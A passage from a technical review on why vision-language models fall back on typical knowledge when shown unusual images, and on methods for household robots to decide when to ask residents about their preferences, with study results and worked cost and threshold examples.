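| Study | Pictures | Error rate on odd pictures | Errors that match the usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lietzow and colleagues | Recoloured objects | At most 14% ("here" question) | Not reported |
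| Vo and colleagues | Altered animals, logos, boards | 83% | About 91% |
| Ma and colleagues | Rare but real scenes | 30% (GPT-5.5) | About 87% |
| Lin and colleagues | Scenes that defy common sense | 40% (GPT-4.1) | Not reported |

### Why the results differ

Lietzow and colleagues conclude that VLMs answer from the picture by default and use prior knowledge only when something calls for it. Wording clearly matters in their experiment, since changing "here" to "usually" in the question changes which answer is right and how often the models give it. But wording can't explain the whole disagreement. Vo and colleagues asked about "this animal", and every question in Ma and colleagues' test begins "In this picture", yet the models they tested still gave the usual answer.

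The kind of feature seems to matter more. Colour covers a whole object, while a third leg is a small detail that the model has to find and count. The best evidence comes from *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested the same models on several kinds of odd picture. Qwen3-VL 32B correctly named the colour of wrongly coloured animals 70% of the time, compared with 92% on ordinary pictures. It correctly identified the relative position of two objects 41% of the time in unusual layouts, compared with 83% on ordinary pictures, and correctly counted the legs on altered animals 4% of the time, compared with 68%.

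The layout test is the closest of these to household arrangement, and the 41% result is well below the 62.5% that the slipper robot needs. The comparison is rough, because the researchers chose layouts that would look unnatural and offered six possible answers. Slippers on a cabinet are probably easier to interpret.

The choice of model also matters. In the InternVL3.5 family, the share of wrong guesses that the model kept fell from 52% at 2 billion parameters to 30% at 38 billion in Ma and colleagues' overall figures, although Ma and colleagues conclude that larger models are no better at resisting their priors. But size can't be the main reason for the disagreement, because the small open models did well on recoloured objects while the much stronger models in Vo and colleagues' test failed on extra legs. Testing the same models on both sets of pictures with varied wording would separate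 the causes, but none of these papers does this.

### Where the network settles the conflict

Lietzow and colleagues also looked inside the models. A VLM passes the picture and the question through a stack of layers, 26 to 42 in the models they used. Each layer contains several *attention heads*, small units that copy information from other parts of the input to the position where the model forms its answer.

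The researchers ran a model twice on the same blue strawberry, once with the "here" question and once with "usually". They then copied the output of a single head from one run into the other and checked whether this pushed the answer towards the other colour. For most heads it made almost no difference, but between 2.5% and 4.8% of all heads, mostly in the second half of the network, had a strong effect.

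Finally, the researchers switched off the heads in this group that had helped to carry the answer across. The models' answers to "usually" changed from red to blue, or the equivalent, in 68% to 96% of cases, while their answers to "here" changed in only 0.8% to 7.5%. So the models mostly need these heads to answer with the remembered colour, but not to answer with the colour in the picture. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed only these heads.

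The result held for colours and also for odd scenes, such as a snowplough clearing sand, though the effects for scenes were smaller and each model was tested on only 17 to 33 pictures. But Lietzow and colleagues studied only pictures for which a model gave the right colour in answer to both questions, between 73 and 212 of the 467 usable pictures. They left out the cases that matter most for the slippers, in which a model gives the usual answer to a question about the picture. Nobody has shown that switching off the same heads would make a VLM notice a bird's third leg.

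Wang and colleagues did study such cases. When a model is shown a picture of a three-legged peacock, some parts of its internal representation stand for "peacock" and others for "leg". Blocking the parts that stood for the animal in each picture raised Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy at counting legs, on ordinary and altered animals together, from 32% to 46%. Blocking the same number of other parts, chosen at random, lowered it to 28%. The representation evidently contained the information about the legs, but recognising the animal had drawn the model towards the usual number. Similarly, removing the backgrounds in Vo and colleagues' pictures raised accuracy by 21 percentage points.

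### Examples in the prompt

If the model already has the information, a designer may be able to get the model to use it without retraining. Wang and colleagues tested this by putting up to 32 solved examples in the prompt, each with a picture, a question and the right answer. Where they could, they mixed ordinary and odd pictures and included each possible answer equally often, so the model couldn't score well just by repeating the most common answer.

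With 16 examples, accuracy on odd pictures rose by 27.2 percentage points for the largest Qwen3-VL model, which has 235 billion parameters, and by 15.1 points for the 32-billion version. On ordinary pictures, accuracy rose by 2.9 points for the larger model and fell by 1.6 points for the smaller one. Wang and colleagues tested models of around 30 billion parameters from five families, and all of them improved overall. Vo and colleagues had found little benefit from examples. Wang and colleagues attribute that result to too few examples with too little variety in the answers.

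The small average change on ordinary pictures hides some real losses. Accuracy at counting legs on normal animals fell by 6 to 7 points in both models. For colour, the 32-billion model went from 70.0% to 96.7% on odd pictures and from 91.7% to 87.9% on ordinary ones. At those rates, the examples reduce the total number of errors only if more than about one picture in eight is odd:

3.8 / (3.8 + 26.7) ≈ 0.125.

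Most things in most homes are probably where people would expect them, so a robot that always used such examples could make more mistakes overall. Using them might still be worthwhile if misreading the resident's few unusual arrangements does more harm than occasionally misreading ordinary ones.

Sixteen or more pictures can also push the prompt past 100,000 tokens, which takes memory and slows the answer. Smaller models gained less from the examples, and on some tasks got worse. The examples need correct answers. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the answers among 32 examples of simple shapes, the largest model's accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. A robot therefore shouldn't build its examples from its own unchecked readings of the room, since those may contain the mistakes the examples are supposed to correct.

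Simpler remedies did little to help. When Ma and colleagues told Qwen3-VL 8B to focus on the image, the share of wrong guesses it kept fell only from 42.7% to 40.6%. Asking it to reason step by step raised the share to 47.7%. Reminding a model of what is usual can also reduce its accuracy. When Wang and colleagues put a sentence such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs" before the question, Qwen3-VL 32B's overall counting accuracy without examples dropped from 33% to 29%. Describing a typical home in a robot's prompt to help it tidy may therefore make it slightly worse at noticing how a particular home differs.

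Examples helped least with layout. The 32-billion-parameter model gained about 5 points on unusual layouts, which would leave it below 50%. If it were no more accurate at recognizing slippers on a cabinet, the robot would still become more certain each day that they belong underneath.

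## Asking the user what matters

When a robot misreads a room or guesses wrongly from a few examples, a resident could often correct it in one sentence if the robot asked. But few people want to answer questions about every object in the house, so designers have to decide when a question is worth the interruption.

### From a detour to a question

Peng and colleagues made an early attempt at this in preference-conditioned language-guided abstraction (PLGA), their 2024 follow-up to LGA, the method that has an LLM choose what the mask keeps. In their example, a person carrying a can to the bin walks straight across the floor when a shirt is lying there, but steers round a drill. The instruction, "throw away the can", doesn't mention the shirt or the drill.

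PLGA handles this in four steps:

1. The system looks for two demonstrations in which the person moved differently although the instruction and the mask were the same. Here the LLM had judged both the shirt and the drill irrelevant, so the mask hid them.
2. GPT-4 receives a list of what the two scenes have in common and how they differ, and is told that the person took different paths. It suggests preferences that might explain this, such as "avoid electronics", and gives each a confidence score. The scores add up to 1.
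3. If one suggestion stands out, the system adopts it. If the scores are too evenly spread, the robot asks the person to describe the preference in words.
4. The LLM selects the relevant objects again, this time with the preference in its prompt. The drill now stays in the mask, and the robot learns its policy from the new masks.

In LGA's notation, the first step is to look for pairs of scenes where f(s, l) = f(s′, l), such as the two rooms with the orchid.

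GPT-4 is told that the path changed but not how. In the simulated tests, the scene lists contained objects and properties such as texture. If the orchid had only moved from the windowsill to the route, and the lists didn't record positions, the lists would be identical and GPT-4 would have no difference to reason from.

### What the tests of PLGA found

Peng and colleagues gave a simulated robot arm nine hidden preferences, three each for picking things up, putting them down and sweeping. These included preferences for ripe tomatoes, for stable surfaces and for keeping away from hot objects. Each preference had 20 demonstrations, half with the relevant feature present. Policies trained with PLGA tended to succeed more often than policies trained with LGA's masks or on raw images, but the improvement was statistically significant for only four of the nine preferences.

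Most people share these nine preferences, so a model's assumptions about what is usual help it explain why somebody sweeps round a hot stove. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well the model would do with unusual users.

Three further tasks depended on personal taste, such as a favourite food. GPT-4's scores were more evenly spread on these than on the original nine, as they should have been. The researchers used these same results to choose the threshold for asking the user, so they didn't show that it would work on new tasks.

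In one study, 12 people stated their preferences in words and also edited GPT-4's lists of relevant features by hand. They found stating a preference less demanding and much less frustrating, and rated their own performance about the same either way. Policies trained on the stated preferences also did better than those that relied on GPT-4's guesses. The study shows that a stated preference can recover much of what a hand-edited list contains. It can't show that the stated preference is more accurate, because the researchers used the hand-edited lists as the right answers.

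Peng and colleagues also tried PLGA on Spot, a four-legged robot. After demonstrations with a drill and a shirt, the robot avoided a laptop, which it had not seen in training. They report that it completed its two tasks consistently, but give no success rate.

### Which questions to ask

APRICOT, by Wang and colleagues, chooses its questions more carefully. It starts with five candidate preferences that all fit the user's two demonstrations of how to fill a fridge. An LLM makes a plan for each candidate and writes 20 yes-or-no questions that might distinguish between the candidates. If one plan would be good enough under nearly all the candidates, the system uses it. Otherwise, it asks the question that should reduce its uncertainty most, updates the probability of each candidate and checks the plans again.

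Across the 100 test cases, this worked better than letting an LLM decide what to ask and when to stop:

| Method | Average questions | Preferences identified |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | 35% |
| LLM runs the whole conversation | about 7.7 | 39% |
| LLM chooses questions and picks from the five candidates | about 4 | 43% |
| APRICOT | 2.15 | 58% |

About two well-chosen questions therefore added 23 percentage points. Results might be better with real users, because an LLM played the user and its wrong answers caused 21% of APRICOT's failures.

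Another 26% of the failures happened because the true preference wasn't among the five candidates. The questions are designed to choose between candidates, so they are unlikely to reveal a preference that isn't among them.

APRICOT can also stop too early. Suppose four of the five candidates agree on a plan, but under the fifth, that plan would put two of the six new items in the wrong place. Each candidate starts with a probability of 0.2, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 2/6 ≈ 0.067. The system stops asking at 0.07 or below, so it would go ahead without asking and misplace those two items if the fifth candidate is the right one.

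CLIPR, a 2026 method by Hyk and Saisubramanian, bases its questions on the decisions the robot will face. An LLM reads sample requests with their possible answers, such as iced tea, water or coffee to go with a sandwich. It looks for differences between the options that the user hasn't mentioned yet and asks about them. It then turns the conversation into a short list of rules, such as "always serve drinks cold".

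The researchers compared this with GATE, in which an LLM asks open-ended questions and keeps the transcript instead of writing rules:

| Test | No preferences | GATE | CLIPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous kitchen requests | 50.3% | 64.0% | 83.3% |
| Putting objects away | 28.0% | 33.8% | 47.8% |
| Choosing which item to fetch | 30.8% | 60.3% | 67.1% |

The last row is the most striking because examples had not helped with fetching, whereas a person can state a whole ranking in one answer. For putting objects away, more than half of the choices were still wrong. Later feedback also contributed to CLIPR's scores, so the initial questions don't account for all of the improvement.

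### Silence when the model is confidently wrong

PLGA and APRICOT query the user only when their predictions are uncertain. A model with a strong default often makes confident predictions, so it may get an unusual user's preferences wrong without querying them.

PLGA measures doubt by the *entropy* of the scores,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

which is high when the scores are even and low when one dominates. It asks when H is at least 1.0. Suppose GPT-4 suggests four reasons for a detour and gives each a score of 0.25. Then H = 2, and the robot asks. If one reason gets 0.94 and the other three get 0.02 each, H ≈ 0.42, and the robot says nothing. (With natural logarithms the values are 1.39 and 0.29, and the outcome is the same.)

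Now suppose the resident of the invented living room steers round a drill lying beside a half-built shelf. GPT-4 gives "avoid electronics" a score of 0.94, but the resident actually wants unfinished work left alone. The robot adopts the wrong reason without asking, keeps laptops in its mask and leaves out the jigsaw, so it may walk across the pieces. Entropy measures how evenly the scores are spread over the suggestions, so it would be just as low if the right reason weren't among them.

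The score of 0.94 might be justified. If 94 out of 100 people who steer round drills do so because drills are electronic, the robot is right to be 94% confident. But it then never asks the six people who have a different reason, even though they are the ones it needed to ask.

This happened in Wang and colleagues' trials. They ran APRICOT's questioning on nine fridge scenarios prepared for a real robot. It asked nothing in five of them, and in two of those five it had inferred the wrong preference. Nine scenarios are too few to estimate how often this happens.

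Not asking can still be reasonable. Asking all 100 households would mean 94 unnecessary questions to prevent six mistakes. That is worthwhile only if a mistake is more than about 16 times as bad as an unnecessary question. Ruining a jigsaw that took several evenings is almost certainly that bad, but putting a mug in the wrong cupboard may not be.

### Better thresholds

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, derives the threshold from such costs. In this system, an LLM reads an instruction to a robot, and a separate rule decides whether to carry it out, ask about it or refuse. By default, an unnecessary question costs 1 and carrying out an ambiguous instruction costs 5. If p is the probability that the instruction is clear, acting has an expected cost of 5(1 − p) and asking has an expected cost of p, so the robot should act only if

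p > 5/6 ≈ 0.83.

The same rule, applied to guesses about preferences, would let a robot act on a score of 0.94. If the penalty for disturbing the jigsaw were 50, the threshold would be 50/51 ≈ 0.98, and the robot would ask.

This depends on having a reliable p. Many systems estimate it by asking the LLM the same question several times and counting the answers. But a model that gives an answer with probability 0.95 will give it ten times out of ten about 60% of the time, and so look completely certain. Derner therefore combines a ten-answer vote with separate scores for ambiguity, feasibility and risk. On household instructions, this reduced the average cost per instruction to 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives. When the system was tuned on household instructions and tested in two settings outside the home, its cost was significantly lower in only half of the comparisons.

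*Conformal prediction* sets the threshold from a model's past mistakes. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) use it for a VLM that chooses between robot movements. They collected situations with known right answers and recorded the probability the VLM gave each right answer. They set the threshold low enough for the right answers to clear it about 85% of the time. During a task, the robot carries out a movement if it is the only one above the threshold, and asks if there are several.

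Suppose a VLM assigns a probability of 0.95 to the cupboard and 0.05 to the desk. With a cutoff of 0.10, the robot puts the mug in the cupboard without asking. If the VLM had often assigned very low probabilities to correct answers, the cutoff might be 0.04, and the robot would ask because the desk would also be above it. An overconfident model therefore leads to more questions. In Yuan and colleagues' tests with ambiguous instructions, such as "move the cup to a bin", asking increased the success rate by a further 15% over a version that used the VLM's judgement without calibration.

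Yuan and colleagues also addressed confident defaults. In one example, a user asks the robot to put a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side", and every movement the robot has generated leads to the right-hand hole. When simply asked to pick one, the VLM confidently chooses the right-hand side. They instead had it first list what the user might mean, with probabilities, and then judge the movements against each meaning. If the list now includes left-handedness at 10%, the option "none of these movements" also gets about 10% instead of almost nothing, which may be enough to make the robot ask the user. This should help with well-known minorities, but a VLM is much less likely to list a habit that only one household has.

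The 85% is an average over situations like those used to set the cutoff. If 15% of homes were unusual, a robot could be wrong in every one of them and still meet the target. Derner also points out that such guarantees no longer hold when the domain changes, and a new home may differ considerably from the ones used for calibration.

Designers also have a reason to have robots ask fewer questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes an LLM planner so that fewer options clear the cutoff and the robot needs help less often. This is good for most users, but developers should check that it doesn't remove questions that unusual users need.

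### Questions that don't depend on doubt

A robot can also ask because something has gone wrong, even if its model is confident. PLGA's first step has this kind of trigger, an unexplained detour. PLGA uses the model's confidence to decide whether to ask the person a question, but only in the third step.

*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the comparison with behaviour. Its system, ALGAE, learns a scoring rule from the user's demonstrations and finds the best path under that rule. If the path differs from what the user did, an LLM suggests what the rule is missing, such as the height of a watering can above the plant, and writes code to measure it. The system repeats this until its path matches the demonstration closely enough.

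The check therefore catches a confident wrong guess only if it leads to the wrong path. A wrong reason that produces the right path would pass, as "avoid electronics" would for the drill. ALGAE also never asks the user for the missing feature, so it depends on the LLM to propose it. In simulation, the researchers knew which features mattered and could compare paths on them, but a home robot wouldn't have this information. They suggest that ideally a person would judge whether the robot was behaving as intended.

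CLIPR gets that judgement by having the user accept or reject each decision. In the main experiments, the researchers simulated these responses from known answers. CLIPR may ask again when its accuracy drops unusually far below its past average, and it adopts a new rule only if the rule does at least as well on earlier decisions. This can catch a confident mistake, but not always. If a robot has been wrong about the mug from the start, its accuracy doesn't drop, so nothing prompts another question after the first two rounds of feedback.

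*EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that bases its questions on what the robot's memory lacks. The user wears smart glasses that share their view with the robot. When the user handles a cup, the system uses an LLM to identify personal information that would change how the robot did household tasks involving cups. It removes anything the user has already told it, then asks about the most useful gap that fits what they are doing. If the user is drinking from the cup, it might ask what they usually drink from it.

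Asking about gaps in the memory avoids much of the problem with confident defaults. A model may be 95% sure that mugs go in cupboards, but if the memory doesn't record where this person keeps this mug, there is still a gap to ask about. The drawback is the number of questions. Hu and colleagues allowed up to three per object, which would come to as many as 900 in a home with 300 objects.

Eighteen people tried the system in a laboratory furnished like a home. They found it easier to know what the robot still needed to learn when it asked them questions than when they had to decide what to teach it, but the overall workload was about the same. Eleven of the 18 preferred to be asked questions while they were tidying, although some found that these interrupted them. The study was about the burden of teaching, so it doesn't show how much better a robot would tidy afterwards.

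### Showing the result before acting

A robot can show what it intends to do whether or not it is unsure. *CLARA* (Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that asks how the user wants a desk or table arranged, then edits a photograph to show the finished scene. The user can approve the picture or explain what is wrong with it. If the system had assumed that the jigsaw belonged in its box, the resident could notice before the robot touched a piece.

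Six people compared the chatbot with Google's Gemini 2.0, which produced a picture without asking any questions. They rated how well the final picture matched their intention on a scale from 1 to 5, and the chatbot scored 2.90 and Gemini 1.40. So the questions helped, but the chatbot's pictures still scored just below the middle of the scale. The work dates from early 2025 and didn't involve a robot. Current image models would probably do much better.

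The orchid matters only for the route, so to protect it the robot would have to show the resident its relevance mask instead, perhaps as a photograph with the ignored objects greyed out. The photograph would show mistakes the model made with high confidence as well as low, but the resident would have to look at it every time and notice that the orchid was grey. PLGA's participants disliked checking lists of features, and people might soon approve such pictures without looking. A robot could reduce the effort by pointing out only the ignored objects close to its planned route.

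### Marking objects directly

When a user answers PLGA's question, the LLM still decides which objects fit the answer. If the resident says "keep away from fragile things", the robot protects the orchid only if the LLM classifies it as fragile. A user who marks the orchid directly doesn't have to rely on that classification.

*Gaze2Act* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets users pick out an object by looking at it. The user wears eye-tracking glasses and gives a voice signal while looking at the object. The system outlines the object in the user's view, finds the most similar-looking object in the robot's camera image, and marks it there. A VLA receives the marked image and a general instruction such as "pick up the outlined object". The mark stays on the object, so the user can look away.

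The researchers tested this on a humanoid robot with 50 trials per task. The other methods received the clearest verbal instruction that the scene allowed. The table gives the share of trials in which the robot identified the intended object among similar ones:

| Object | Words only | Better of two methods that locate the object from words | Gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 44% | 96% | 92% |
| Bread | 28% | 40% | 98% |
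| Fruit | 30% | 80% | 100% |

Words worked about as well as gaze for the cups, once another model had turned the words into a mask. For the bread, even a careful description often failed, and gaze was much more reliable.

These marks tell the robot which object to handle. To protect the orchid or the jigsaw, the resident would need another kind of mark that meant "leave this alone" or "keep water away from this", and the robot would have to remember it. Gaze also works only when the resident is there wearing the glasses, and many people would presumably rather have the tidying done while they are out.
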